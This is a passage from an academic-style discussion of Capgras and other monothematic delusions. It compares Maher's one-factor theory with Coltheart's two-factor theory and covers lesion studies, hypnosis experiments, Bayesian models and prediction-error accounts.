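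They conclude that neither kind of belief is generally a disorder of belief, but they accept that a patient's experience can be disordered and that delusions can do severe harm. They care where the fault lies partly because a therapist needs to know what to treat.

The most obvious difference between conspiracy theorists and Capgras patients is that conspiracy theorists have fellow believers. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett reply that the idea of replacement is familiar too, for instance from rumours that a look-alike replaced Paul McCartney. They add that the intensity of a patient's experience may make up for the lack of social support, but admit that they have no formal way to weigh one against the other. This is the weakest part of their case, because fellow believers can give a conspiracy theorist new arguments and a sense of belonging, which the Capgras patient has to do without.

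### The exchange with Nie

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024) replied to Nie in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, and Nie (2025) answered them in *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*.

Nie's central objection is that the experience does not explain why the patient chooses this particular belief. A man who feels nothing when he sees his wife could conclude that he has fallen out of love or had a stroke. Either would be a better explanation than an impostor, and the patient often knows that the evidence is against him. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply that people believe implausible things all the time for reasons we readily understand. For example, people may trust their own experience too much or find one answer more comforting than another.

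Nie responds with the example of a mother who insists that her son is innocent although she knows how strong the evidence against him is. Nie thinks that her belief also requires an abnormal cause, perhaps an impression so compelling that it produces belief regardless of the evidence. This concedes much to the other side. If the same cause operates in ordinary loyal parents, it is hard to see why we should call it abnormal. But Nie's original question remains unanswered, because even if the patient's reasoning is within the normal range, we still don't know why he settled on an impostor.

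Some defenders of Maher answer that the experience is so intense that it overwhelms deliberation. Nie points out that a person in a rush would be more likely to seize on an obvious explanation than a far-fetched one. Nie also objects that no neuropsychological evidence shows the experience to be so profound. This is right, since the skin conductance studies recorded a missing response, which does not suggest overwhelming feeling. If Coltheart is correct that patients are aware of nothing before the belief itself, the appeal to intensity fails completely.

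An endorsement account would avoid the problem. If the patient's wife already looks like an impostor to him, he does not have to choose between explanations. Nie argues that this account is incompatible with Maher's view of delusions as explanations, while Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof think the two can be combined. What patients experience matters more here than what Maher meant, and the main evidence for such a rich experience is what patients say once they are already deluded.

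Nie also objects that some people have the experience but no delusion. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof repeat that they never claimed the experience always produces a delusion, and they are clearly right on this point.

Nie's appeal to tests of reasoning is less successful. In one test, an experimenter draws beads from one of two jars, one with 85 red beads for every 15 yellow and the other with the reverse. Participants say when they are confident which jar the beads are coming from, and people with delusions tend to decide after fewer beads. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof point out that this makes their decisions closer to optimal by probability theory, because other people are too cautious. People who decide quickly are also no more likely to stick to their answers. Most of the evidence comes from people with schizophrenia, and the evidence for monothematic delusions is mixed.

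In the 2025 answer, Nie says that many two-factor theorists abandoned this bias long ago. Nie also denies having defended their theory in particular, and claims only to have argued that something is missing from Maher's. Nie adds that other proposed second factors, such as impaired working memory, are at least associated with delusions, whereas nobody has produced evidence that patients arrive at their explanations normally. Such evidence is hard to provide for Maher's theory, because its main claim is that a certain fault is absent. But the failure to find a fault is only weak support for the theory, because most studies have tested people with a different condition.

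The vagueness of "normal range" is a more serious problem. Nie argues that if one-factor theorists need not say where normal reasoning ends, someone else could call the patient's experience normal too, which would leave a theory with no factors. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply that everyone in the debate accepts that the experience is abnormal. They add that they had given a criterion for abnormal reasoning, which Nie overlooked. Reasoning is abnormal if it is unusually resistant to correction, given such experiences. But this criterion could count against them. To apply it, we would need to know how most people react when a relative's face stops producing the usual response. If nearly all of them soon accept a doctor's explanation, then a patient who rejects it for years is outside the normal range by this criterion.

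Nie's last objection is that deluded patients respond to contrary evidence differently from conspiracy theorists. Conspiracy theorists typically explain it away, for example by treating an official report as part of the plot, while deluded patients often admit that the evidence counts against them and keep the belief anyway. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply that they never said the two kinds of irrationality were the same, only that ordinary differences between people could explain each. This corrects a misreading, but it makes the comparison less useful. If delusions persist in a different way, the fact that conspiracy thinking is normal doesn't show that this way is normal too.

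### What one bad signal could do

If the one-factor theory is right about Capgras delusion, a person whose reasoning is healthy can acquire a narrow false belief and keep it, as long as one source of information keeps misleading him. The belief stays on one theme because the faulty signal concerns only one kind of thing. It lasts because the signal continues, so a man with the delusion gets what seems to be fresh evidence whenever he looks at his wife, while he hears other people's arguments only now and then.

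DS accepted his father as genuine for no more than a week before relapsing. This fits the account, because his father's face presumably still failed to produce the normal response. But a lasting fault in evaluating beliefs could also have caused the relapse, so his case does not show which theory is right.

On the one-factor view, good reasoning protects a person from delusion only if it leads them to distrust the experience. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett quote a patient who had begun to do this. Her mother looked different to her, and she wondered, "Have I changed?"

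For some monothematic delusions, nobody has found a bad signal. A person with primary erotomania is convinced, sometimes for decades, that someone of high status is secretly in love with them. One patient took certain number plates and the colour purple for messages of love, though nothing was obviously wrong with how the patient saw them. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that such patients wrongly find ordinary events significant, often after an emotional trauma such as a divorce. That could count as an abnormal experience, but almost anything can feel significant, so the theme of the delusion would have to come from the patient's wishes and history.

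## The view that the evaluation of beliefs is also damaged

Some people with brain damage have lost the bodily response to familiar faces but don't think that impostors have replaced their relatives. If Maher was right that losing this response is enough to cause Capgras delusion, they would have it. Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon, Martin Davies and others, who developed the two-factor theory from 2000 onwards, conclude that deluded patients must also have something wrong with the way they evaluate beliefs.

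### Patients who lack the response but have no delusion

The main evidence comes from four people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) reports that all four recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin conductance responses to those faces were no larger than to strangers' faces. Capgras patients show the same pattern, but these four had no delusion.

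Coltheart and colleagues see two ways to explain this. Either the missing response has nothing to do with Capgras delusion, or Capgras patients have a further impairment that the four lacked. They choose the second explanation because the missing response fits the content of the delusion too well to be a coincidence.

The argument shows that the two groups differ, but not how. The four patients may have thought of an impostor and dismissed the idea, as two-factor theorists suppose. Or the idea may never have occurred to them, in which case the difference could lie in how people come up with hypotheses.

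Coltheart and colleagues make similar comparisons for other delusions. For each one, they look for people who have the proposed first factor but not the delusion.

| Delusion | People with a similar impairment but no delusion |
|---|---|
| Fregoli | A patient with left-sided brain damage who found strangers' faces highly familiar |
| Cotard | People with pure autonomic failure, whose skin does not respond to sudden touches or loud noises |
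| Mirrored-self misidentification | People with poor face perception, and people who take mirrors for windows |
| Somatoparaphrenia | Many people with a paralysed left arm |
| Alien control (someone else controls one's movements) | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from moving |

The comparison works best for somatoparaphrenia, because doctors can easily confirm the paralysis in patients with and without the delusion, and many paralysed patients agree that the arm is theirs. It is much weaker for Cotard delusion, because the first factor there is a conjecture.

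Maher's reply, that people without the delusion probably had a weaker or briefer experience, applies here too. The 1995 recordings can't rule this out, because they measured sweating and not how the faces felt to the people tested.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow people from soon after a brain injury, before any delusion begins. They would measure responses to relatives' faces, ask how those faces felt, and separately test how readily each person gives up a mistaken idea on a neutral subject. If the people who later became deluded had the same responses and feelings as the others but were much worse at giving up mistaken ideas, that would strongly favour the two-factor theory. If the two groups differed only in their experiences, the results would be compatible with Maher's theory. The researchers would also need scores from healthy people, to show whether the deluded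 people's reasoning fell outside the normal range.

### Which step goes wrong

Theorists disagree about what kind of fault the second factor is, and Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett distinguish three proposals. It could be a bias, such as a tendency to trust what one observes even if that means changing many other beliefs. It could be a deficit, in which the patient has partly lost the ability to evaluate beliefs. Or it could be a performance error, in which the patient still has that ability but fails to use it properly.

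Coltheart thinks it is a deficit, but for years he and his colleagues described it only in general terms. Coltheart and Davies (2021), in *How unexpected observations lead to new beliefs*, set out a more detailed model. They based it on the work of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the concept of abductive inference, and on the idea that new beliefs begin when an expectation fails. The model has eight steps, which for a man with Capgras delusion would go roughly as follows:

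1. Something unexpected happens: his body does not respond to his wife's face.
2. A hypothesis occurs to him: this woman is a stranger who looks like his wife.
3. He considers whether the hypothesis would explain what happened. It would, because people do not respond strongly to strangers.
4. He judges that the hypothesis is worth pursuing.
5. He works out what else would be true if it were correct. For example, a stranger would not know what happened on their honeymoon.
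6. He tests this prediction by asking her, and she describes the honeymoon accurately.
7. He considers the hypothesis in the light of her answer. He should now reject it, but he does not.
8. He adopts the hypothesis as a belief.

In *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief* (2021), Coltheart and Davies argue that the failure occurs at the seventh step. They define the second factor as a failure to reject hypotheses despite evidence against them. On this account, the earlier steps can all work normally.

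The model also helps show where the theory differs from Maher's. Peirce accepted that people sometimes go straight from the fourth step to the eighth, when a hypothesis explains a puzzling event so well that they don't test it. Coltheart and Davies suggest that Maher's account could work this way. A healthy person might well skip the tests, but it is harder to see how they could go on doing so for years while other people kept presenting the results.

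Some patients' remarks fit the seventh step less well. The man in the 1979 case agreed that his story was unbelievable, so he had apparently considered the evidence and seen that it counted against his belief, but he failed to change his mind. If this is typical, the fault may lie between judging a hypothesis implausible and giving it up.

Coltheart and Davies relate their proposal to research on a bias against disconfirmatory evidence, a tendency to keep an interpretation after learning facts that count against it. Some of this research compares people in the general population who are more prone to odd beliefs with people who are less prone to them. These studies show that the bias can be measured, but someone with a few odd beliefs may be very different from someone with Capgras delusion.

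### A weakened ability

Two-factor theorists do not claim that patients have lost all ability to evaluate beliefs. Coltheart and colleagues describe the ability as impaired but not abolished, and they use this remaining ability to explain why patients don't come to believe every odd idea that occurs to them.

This would explain why some patients' delusions come and go. Coltheart has described two people with Capgras delusion who sometimes identified their relatives correctly and at other times called them impostors. He and his colleagues suggest that relatives and doctors may present enough evidence for a patient to reject the delusion, even though his ability to do so is weakened. Once he agrees, they stop arguing, but his wife's face still doesn't produce the normal response. With nobody supplying evidence against it, the delusion returns. The same reasoning would explain why therapists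 can sometimes help by working through alternative explanations with a patient, even when the delusion results from brain damage.

The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. The theory fits a patient who resists argument, because his evaluation is impaired, and also one who gives way, because it is not abolished. To test it, researchers need to measure how well a patient evaluates beliefs without relying on what he says about the delusion.

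Denial of paralysis after a stroke, known as anosognosia for hemiplegia, is an unusual case for the theory because it involves an ordinary, long-held belief that was true until the stroke. Coltheart and colleagues point out that even patients who cannot feel that the limb isn't moving can see it stay still when a doctor asks them to lift it, which should be enough to change their minds. In patients who still deny the paralysis, the second factor would be preventing them from giving up the old belief.

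Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, review anosognosia for paralysis, in which patients believe they are not paralysed. Some doctors expected that demonstrating the paralysis would convince patients, but the patients remained adamant, although they could acknowledge other problems such as back pain or a hernia. Some explanations give difficulty in updating beliefs a central part. Rival explanations include emotional denial and faulty monitoring of movement, and Langer and Bogousslavsky conclude that more than one mechanism is probably involved. Anosognosia is therefore good evidence that a narrow belief can survive plain contradiction, but it does not show that a general fault in evaluation is responsible.

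### The case for the right frontal lobe

If one impairment contributes to every monothematic delusion, patients with different delusions might have damage in the same place. Coltheart and his colleagues think this place is the right lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. In *Belief, delusion, hypnosis, and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, Coltheart, Cox and colleagues (2018) collect the evidence and suggest that the upper part of this area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, may be especially important.

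In one review of 22 patients with Capgras delusion, Fregoli delusion or reduplication, 18 had right frontal lesions and two more had diffuse damage on both sides. That proportion is higher than expected by chance, and the pattern is clearer than in the review of 26 Capgras cases described earlier. But a review of deluded patients can't show how many people have the same damage without having a delusion.

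Some individual cases are more informative. One patient's Capgras delusion disappeared after surgeons removed a tumour from the right frontal region. Another patient developed mirrored-self misidentification after a small stroke in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A third, whom Thiel and colleagues described in 2014, had Capgras delusion and a large right prefrontal lesion that spared the ventromedial area. In a brain scan, the partner's face did not activate two areas on the left side that help to process faces. Coltheart and colleagues think this patient had both of their factors. The missing activity would explain why the idea of an impostor arose, and the lesion would explain why the patient did not reject it.

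Doctors sometimes run cold water into a patient's ear to test the balance system. In two patients with somatoparaphrenia, cold water in the left ear temporarily removed the delusion, and such patients agree for some hours that the paralysed arm is their own. Scans of other people show that the procedure activates the right prefrontal cortex, so it may have improved the patients' judgement. However, the balance system also contributes to our sense of where our body is, so the water may instead have restored the feeling of owning the arm.

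An experiment on healthy people partly answers this. Most people think they are less likely than their peers to get various diseases. In 2013 Ryan McKay and colleagues found that cold water in the left ear made people more realistic about these risks, while cold water in the right ear had no effect. A change in how people sense their bodies would not obviously produce that result. But the improvement was small, and judging the risk of illness more realistically is very different from being able to reject a delusion.

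Later studies of patients have had mixed results. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, a 2020 case study, uses brain scans from before and after a delusion began, which are rarely available. Around the time the delusion appeared, the right middle frontal gyrus (part of the lateral prefrontal cortex) changed, as did a region near the middle of the brain that includes the posterior cingulate. This timing fits the theory, but the patient had a progressive brain disease that had already affected other areas on the right.

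*Incidence and lesions causative of delusional misidentification syndrome after stroke*, also from 2020, compares stroke patients who had a Fregoli-type delusion with 24 who did not. Everyone in both groups had damage in the right half of the brain and tended to ignore things on their left, so neither problem is enough to cause the delusion. The deluded patients scored lower on a short test of general mental ability, but not significantly lower on a short test of frontal lobe functions, where the two-factor theory would predict a difference. The frontal test may be too crude to detect a specific problem with evaluating beliefs.

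Brain imaging gives the proposed site only limited support. *When images come to life* (Bertrand, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes four people with dementia who believed that people in photographs were alive. One man gave them blankets. When questioned, he acknowledged that they were photographs but said that his behaviour was logical and kind. Scans showed reduced brain metabolism on the right in all four patients, but two had a greater reduction on the left, and their symptoms were no different. All four also had widespread changes outside the frontal lobes, so the scans cannot isolate the area responsible.

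### Lesions in different places

Lesions in many different places can cause these delusions, which is a problem for any theory that ties belief evaluation to one area. In *Finding the imposter*, Darby, Laganiere and colleagues (2017) looked instead at the areas connected to the lesions. They collected 17 cases of delusional misidentification caused by a brain lesion and marked each lesion on a standard map of the brain. They then looked for regions functionally connected to each lesion's location, meaning that activity in the two places tends to be correlated.

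All 17 lesion locations were connected to the left retrosplenial cortex, an area deep in the back of the brain. In earlier scanning studies, this was the region that responded most strongly when people found something familiar. Sixteen of the 17 were also connected to the region of the right frontal cortex that responded most strongly when events violated people's expectations. Lesions that caused four other neurological conditions did not show this pattern (p < 0.0001).

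Fifteen lesions that had caused other kinds of delusion were connected to the regions that respond to violated expectations but not to the familiarity regions. This fits the two-factor theory, because the connection shared by all the delusions would correspond to the second factor and the connection specific to misidentification to the first.

Darby and colleagues also show how one lesion could disturb both familiarity and belief evaluation, if it is connected to the regions responsible for each. This addresses a common doubt about the theory, that a patient would be unlikely to have two separate impairments by coincidence.

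The results are less clear about the exact site. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Blurring the person you love* (2016), the frontal region that Darby's team identified was in the ventral, or lower, part of the frontal cortex, whereas Coltheart and colleagues favour the dorsolateral part. The familiarity result is also hard to interpret. Hong (2025), in *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe*, points out that all 17 connections to the left retrosplenial cortex were negative, so activity there normally falls when activity at the lesion site rises. A lesion might therefore make the retrosplenial cortex, which was undamaged, more active, and it is not obvious how that would make a familiar person seem strange.

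A more basic limitation is that the study did not test how well the patients evaluated beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett warns that people with brain damage may still reason within the normal range. That warning applies even more strongly here, because a lesion can be connected to a region without damaging it.

### Hypnosis and magnetic stimulation

Coltheart's group has also tried to reproduce delusions in healthy people. Under hypnosis, people who are highly responsive to suggestion have temporarily believed that their reflection was a stranger or that their arm belonged to someone else. The group has produced versions of Fregoli delusion, erotomania and alien control in the same way. They think the hypnotist's suggestion acts as the first factor by supplying the idea, and hypnosis acts as the second by weakening the person's ability to reject it.

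*Hypnosis and belief* (Connors, 2015) reviews experiments in which hypnosis reproduced the strong conviction of delusions and their resistance to counterevidence. But a hypnotised person has agreed to follow the suggestions of someone they trust, whereas a patient with Capgras delusion holds on to an idea that everyone around them rejects.

The 2018 study combined hypnosis with magnetic stimulation of the brain. If hypnosis works by weakening belief evaluation, and if belief evaluation depends on the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, then disrupting that area should make people respond more strongly to hypnotic suggestions. The researchers applied one magnetic pulse per second over the area for five minutes, which briefly reduces its activity. For comparison, they stimulated the top of each participant's head in the same way.

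After each round of stimulation, a hypnotist who did not know which area had been stimulated gave two of four suggestions: that a magnetic force was pulling the participant's hands together, that an arm was so light it would rise, that an arm was too stiff to bend, and that there was a sour taste in the participant's mouth. Participants rated how strongly they felt each effect from 0 to 5, and the experimenter rated the strength of their visible response as a percentage of the maximum.

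An experiment with 12 people found no sign that stimulating the left side increased their responses. A second experiment, with 39 people, stimulated the right side. The mean visible response was 44.3 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent after stimulation of the top of the head. The Bayes factor was 7.1, so the data were about seven times as probable if the stimulation had the expected kind of effect as if it had none. But participants' ratings of how strongly they felt the suggestions barely differed, with a mean of 2.80 compared with 2.72, and the Bayes factor of 0.66 was inconclusive.

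The researchers had planned to keep testing people until the participants' own ratings gave a clear answer, but the ratings never did. After 13 people, one way of calculating the Bayes factor put it above 3, which would have counted as a positive result under the plan. The experiment continued because of a misunderstanding about which method to use, and the evidence then weakened. The researchers stopped at 39 people because it seemed they would not get a clear result.

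Coltheart and colleagues suggest that the visible response reflects what a person believes, while the rating reflects what the person feels. They call this speculative, and it is a little strained, because someone who had come to believe their arm was stiff would presumably also say it felt stiff. The experiment is a clever test of the theory, but its support depends on a difference of four percentage points in how far students moved or grimaced.

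### Corlett's objections

In *Factor one, familiarity and frontal cortex*, Corlett (2019), a psychiatry researcher at Yale, re-examined the four patients on whom the main argument rests. Another publication describes their injuries and responses more fully. They lacked skin responses to psychologically significant stimuli in general, not only to familiar faces. Their damage included the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex as well as the ventromedial area.

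If the four patients had a broader loss of response than Capgras patients, they may not have had the same first factor, in which case the comparison fails. The frontal damage is a bigger problem for Coltheart's account, which holds that damage to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex stops a patient from rejecting the idea of an impostor. These patients apparently had that damage as well as the missing response, but no delusion.

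McKay, who helped develop the two-factor theory, replied that its supporters had already dealt with the point about the breadth of the patients' deficits, and that Corlett had overstated the point about frontal damage. In a rejoinder, Corlett (2019) accepted that McKay's reply softened some of the objections, but he did not change his mind about the theory. A two-factor theorist could say that the dorsolateral damage was too slight to impair the patients' judgement. To show this, someone would have needed to test how well the four patients evaluated beliefs.

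Frontal damage may also cause the first factor. The four patients lacked a response to familiar faces because of damage that was mainly frontal. A frontal lesion in someone with Capgras delusion is therefore not enough to show that the person evaluates beliefs badly. The patient Thiel and colleagues described is better evidence than most, because the lesion spared the ventromedial area.

Corlett also objected that nobody had found a double dissociation between perception and belief evaluation. A double dissociation is a pair of cases showing that either of two abilities can fail without the other. Tranel and colleagues had described one for faces by contrasting their four patients with people with prosopagnosia. Corlett wanted a patient with Capgras delusion who evaluated beliefs badly but perceived normally. He added that such a patient would refute the theory, since one impairment would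 then have been enough to cause the delusion.

McKay compared this to asking for a patient with measles who had never been exposed to the virus. Nie (2019), in *Continuing commentary*, replies that the theory does not need such a patient, because its main argument requires only people with the first factor and no delusion. To show a double dissociation, it would be enough to find a person who evaluates beliefs badly, perceives normally and has no Capgras delusion. Nie is right, because the theory says both impairments are necessary and so gives no reason to expect the delusion in someone who has only one.

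Another of Corlett's objections is that Coltheart cannot treat belief evaluation as a module, because he defines a module as a mental system that handles one kind of information, and belief evaluation deals with every subject. Nie answers that this misreads Coltheart, who regards face recognition as a module but belief evaluation as a general ability. Corlett also complained that the theory assigns a complex ability to a single patch of cortex, when neuroscientists now think that such abilities depend on networks. In reply, Nie can quote Coltheart and colleagues, who wrote in 2011 that belief evaluation probably involves a circuit of several regions. Their focus on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is a claim about what the evidence shows, and the theory could still be right if that claim were wrong.

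Corlett's last complaint was that the theory seems to rule out any influence of belief on perception, although many experiments suggest that such influence exists. Nie denies that the theory rules this out. He writes that the two factors might always occur together, that the abnormal experience might itself disrupt reasoning, or that poor evaluation might contribute to the abnormal experience. This answers the complaint, but if the two factors can cause each other and need never occur separately, few patterns of cases could count against the theory. A patient with a monothematic delusion who proves, on good tests, to evaluate beliefs as well as other people do still could.

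The two sides also interpret some of the same data differently. In a 2007 brain-scanning study by Corlett and colleagues, participants had to work out what an imaginary patient was allergic to. Results that violated their expectations activated the right lateral prefrontal cortex. The activation was weaker in people with psychosis, and weakest in those with the most delusion-like thoughts. Coltheart and colleagues take this as evidence that the area evaluates beliefs, while Corlett takes it as evidence that delusions arise from faulty prediction error, the brain's signal of a difference between what it expected and what it received.

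## Delusion as probabilistic inference

Both interpretations of the 2007 scanning study assume that people weigh new evidence against what they already believe. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this with probabilities. Theorists have used it to ask whether a man whose body no longer responds to his wife's face could reasonably suspect an impostor, and at what point that suspicion becomes unreasonable.

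### The Capgras case in numbers

Suppose that a man meets his wife at home and his body does not respond to her face as it usually does. Either the woman is his wife, or she is a stranger who looks like her. With two hypotheses, the easiest form of Bayes' rule compares their odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that she is a stranger, as he judged them before he saw her face. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a missing response if she is a stranger, divided by its probability if she is his wife. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which he should accept afterwards. If S stands for stranger, W for wife and O for the missing response, the rule is:

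P(S|O) / P(W|O) = [P(S) / P(W)] × [P(O|S) / P(O|W)]

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2010), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, suppose that the missing response has a probability of 999 in 1,000 if the woman is a stranger and 1 in 1,000 if she is the man's wife, so the likelihood ratio is 999. They set the prior probability that she is a stranger at 1 in 100, which makes the prior odds 1 to 99. The posterior odds are then 999 to 99, or about 10 to 1, so the man should be 91 per cent sure that the woman is not his wife.

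The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the likelihoods stay the same and only the prior changes, the results are as follows.

| Prior probability of a stranger | Posterior odds (stranger to wife) | Posterior probability of a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 to 1 | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 100 | 1 per cent |
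| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |

If the man's prior probability that the woman is a stranger is one in a million, he should remain 99.9 per cent sure that she is his wife, even though the evidence favours a stranger by almost a thousand to one. The likelihood ratio would have to be about a million to bring him to even odds, so the probability of a missing response to his wife could be no more than about one in a million. That figure is hard to defend, because strokes, head injuries and drugs can all disturb bodily responses and are much more common than that. But Bayes' rule uses the probabilities a person actually assigns, and a man who had never heard of such effects might think a missing response almost impossible.

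### A reasonable start and a failure to update

Coltheart and colleagues use this calculation to defend part of Maher's theory. They argue that a person who concludes that his wife is a stranger has not yet made a mistake, because the stranger hypothesis explains the missing response much better than the hypothesis that she is his wife, by enough to outweigh its low prior.

They then have to explain why the four patients with ventromedial damage, who also lacked the response, had no delusion. They conjecture that such patients do believe at first that they are looking at a stranger, but soon change their minds because of later evidence. Friends and relatives recognise the woman, she wears a ring with the wife's initials, and she knows things that only the wife could know. All this is much more probable if she is the wife, but the Capgras patients do not take it into account. This failure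 to revise a belief is the second factor in the 2010 model, and Coltheart and colleagues tentatively attribute it to damage in the right frontal lobe.

They grant that a rational person may be slow to accept such evidence. Suppose the man is 99 per cent sure that the woman is a stranger, and that some piece of evidence has a probability of 90 per cent if she is his wife and 1 per cent if she is not. Before he learns of it, he should give it a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90, or just under 2 per cent, so he has some reason to doubt a rumour of it. But once he has seen the ring himself, he should accept that it is there. This evidence would reduce his confidence from 99 to 52 per cent, and a second, independent piece of the same strength would reduce it to about 1 per cent. A man who goes on believing for years that she is a stranger therefore departs very far from the rule.

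According to Coltheart and colleagues, patients often explain such evidence away. If someone asks how they know the woman is not their wife, they mention nonexistent differences in looks or behaviour.

The weakest part of the model is its claim about the ventromedial patients. Coltheart and colleagues know of no evidence that any of these patients ever mistook a spouse for a stranger. They suggest that researchers could test this by asking patients to identify their spouses immediately after the injury.

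### McKay's objections

McKay, in *Delusional Inference* (2012), accepts that there is a second factor but thinks the 2010 model misdescribes it. He objects first that its prior for the stranger hypothesis is far too high. A man who gave that hypothesis a probability of 1 in 100, and who met his wife once a day, would expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay tries a prior of 0.00027, or one impostor every ten years. A man with this prior would still be unusually suspicious, but his posterior probability that the woman was a stranger would be only 21 per cent, so he would go on believing she was his wife.

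Coltheart and colleagues themselves cited David Hume's argument that a witness's report should not convince us of a miracle, because miracles are so improbable to begin with. McKay replies that it would also be almost miraculous for an exact double to replace one's wife.

Defenders of the model could say that the missing response is even stronger evidence than their figures imply. McKay answers that evidence strong enough to overcome both such a low prior and the wife's own word should also overcome what friends and doctors say, since the response is still missing when they argue with the patient. He therefore doubts that the ventromedial patients could have formed the belief and then given it up.

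This objection is weaker than it looks, because the posterior odds already include both the low prior and the missing response. If those odds are 10 to 1 that the woman is a stranger, later evidence has to overcome only those odds, however strong the missing response was. A single piece of evidence that favours her being the wife by 90 to 1 would shift the odds to 9 to 1 that she is the wife.

McKay's objection about timing is more serious. If patients cannot use new evidence, they should not have been able to use the missing response either, since it was also new evidence at first. A patient would have to lose the response, form the belief, and only then lose the ability to revise beliefs, all before his family had time to correct him. He should also be unable to learn that the government or the weather had changed, but McKay knows of no sign that deluded patients are this rigid.

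The theory already allows a reply, because Coltheart and colleagues describe the ability to revise beliefs as weakened, not lost. They argue that because the response is always missing, its absence is too strong for the weakened ability to overcome. If so, the exact timing of the two impairments matters much less. A man who already had the second impairment could still become convinced of the delusion because of the missing response, and could still learn that the weather had changed.

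### A bias towards explaining the data

McKay's own proposal develops an idea that Tony Stone and Andrew Young published in 1997. They suggested that healthy people balance two aims when they form beliefs, keeping the beliefs they already have and accepting what their senses present. They thought deluded people lean too far towards their senses. Aimola Davies and Davies amended this in 2009, describing the second aim as accepting whatever hypothesis best explains a striking piece of evidence. McKay calls the tendency to lean too far towards this aim a bias towards explanatory adequacy.

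Stone and Young doubted that any general rule could set the right balance. McKay argues that Bayes' rule does so, because it gives existing beliefs their weight through the prior and new evidence its weight through the likelihoods. He can then describe the bias as a measurable departure from the rule. In his model, a biased person acts as if the hypotheses had been closer to equally probable at the start. With two hypotheses, the formula is:

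adjusted prior = prior − x × (prior − 0.5)

Here x is the strength of the bias. If x is 0, the person follows Bayes' rule, and as x approaches 1, the prior's influence falls to zero. McKay sets x at 0.02, which raises the prior for a stranger from 0.00027 to about 0.01. The posterior probability is then 91 per cent again, so a small bias leads to the delusion even with a realistic prior.

The model also avoids the other difficulties. On this account, the patients with ventromedial damage lack the bias, so they never come to believe that a familiar person is a stranger. It also does not matter whether the bias or the missing response comes first.

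Small values of x have such large effects because they prevent any hypothesis from being very improbable. With x at 0.02, even a prior of one in a million becomes about one in a hundred, and the posterior is still 91 per cent. But a person with this bias should also accept any other wild idea that made some observation more than about a hundred times as probable as the truth did. Patients with only one delusion are therefore a problem for the model unless such observations are very rare.

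It is less clear why the delusion would last, because the ring and the family's testimony are also evidence. Suppose that together they favour her being his wife by 10,000 to 1. Under McKay's formula, a man who was 91 per cent sure that she was a stranger should drop to about 0.1 per cent. The next time he saw her and had no response, the formula would raise the prior to about 1 per cent, and the posterior would return to 92 per cent. The formula therefore predicts a patient who accepts arguments and then relapses, much as DS did when his father claimed to have sent the impostor to China, but not one who never gives way. It also counts every missing response as fresh evidence, whereas a careful reasoner would realise that they probably all have the same cause.

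Researchers could test the bias directly. McKay points out that the usual task with jars of beads is unsuitable, because participants start with no reason to think one jar more likely than the other, so ignoring the prior makes no difference. If the experimenter said beforehand that one jar was much more likely, people with the bias should give that information too little weight.

### How prediction errors could produce a delusion

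McKay also suggests what might cause the bias in the brain, namely an excess of prediction error. Other researchers had already made this signal the basis of a theory of its own. Corlett, Honey and Fletcher (2016), in *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis*, describe a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain uses past experience to predict what will happen next.
2. When something else happens, it registers a prediction error.
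3. It gives the error a weight that depends on how reliable the error seems. Researchers call this reliability precision.
4. In psychosis, errors arise when nothing surprising has happened, or unreliable errors get too much weight.
5. Ordinary events then attract attention and seem significant, and the person feels that the world has changed.
6. The person forms a belief that explains these events.
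7. The belief guides what the person notices and how they interpret it, so they keep finding support for it.

The weighting matters because many errors are not worth learning from. Someone who sees an apple tree without apples should not stop associating apple trees with apples, since it may be winter. The weighting may fail in the early stages of schizophrenia. In Bortolotti and Miyazono's example, a person notices the colours of the doors in a street, feels that the pattern must have a reason, and concludes that an unknown organisation is sending a secret message.

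### Experimental support

The 2007 experiment on food allergies was an important early test. Bortolotti and Miyazono point out that the difference in prefrontal activity between wrong and correct predictions was smaller in the patients than in other people, as if correct predictions had surprised the patients too.

By the time patients see a researcher, they have usually had their delusions for a while and are taking medication. Researchers therefore also use ketamine, an anaesthetic that at low doses can briefly cause psychosis-like experiences in healthy people. Corlett and colleagues report that patients in a first episode of psychosis and healthy people on ketamine had similar abnormal prefrontal responses in the same task. The abnormality was greater in patients with more severe delusions.

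In *Confidence and psychosis* (2015), Vinckier, Gaillard and colleagues examined how ketamine affects learning. Twenty-one healthy volunteers did the same task on ketamine and on a placebo. On each trial they saw one of two symbols and bet either £1 or 10p. One symbol won 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swapped roles after every 60 trials. To do well, participants had to notice the swaps but ignore occasional losses due to chance. In the last ten trials before a swap, they made the better choice 87 per cent of the time on the placebo and 81 per cent of the time on ketamine.

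Vinckier and colleagues conclude that ketamine made people doubt what they had learned, so that they reacted to chance events. The effect was modest and appeared only in a follow-up comparison of the task's last trials. The drug made no significant difference over the task as a whole. Persistent doubt might also describe the beginning of a psychosis, but people with an established Capgras delusion are usually too certain of their belief.

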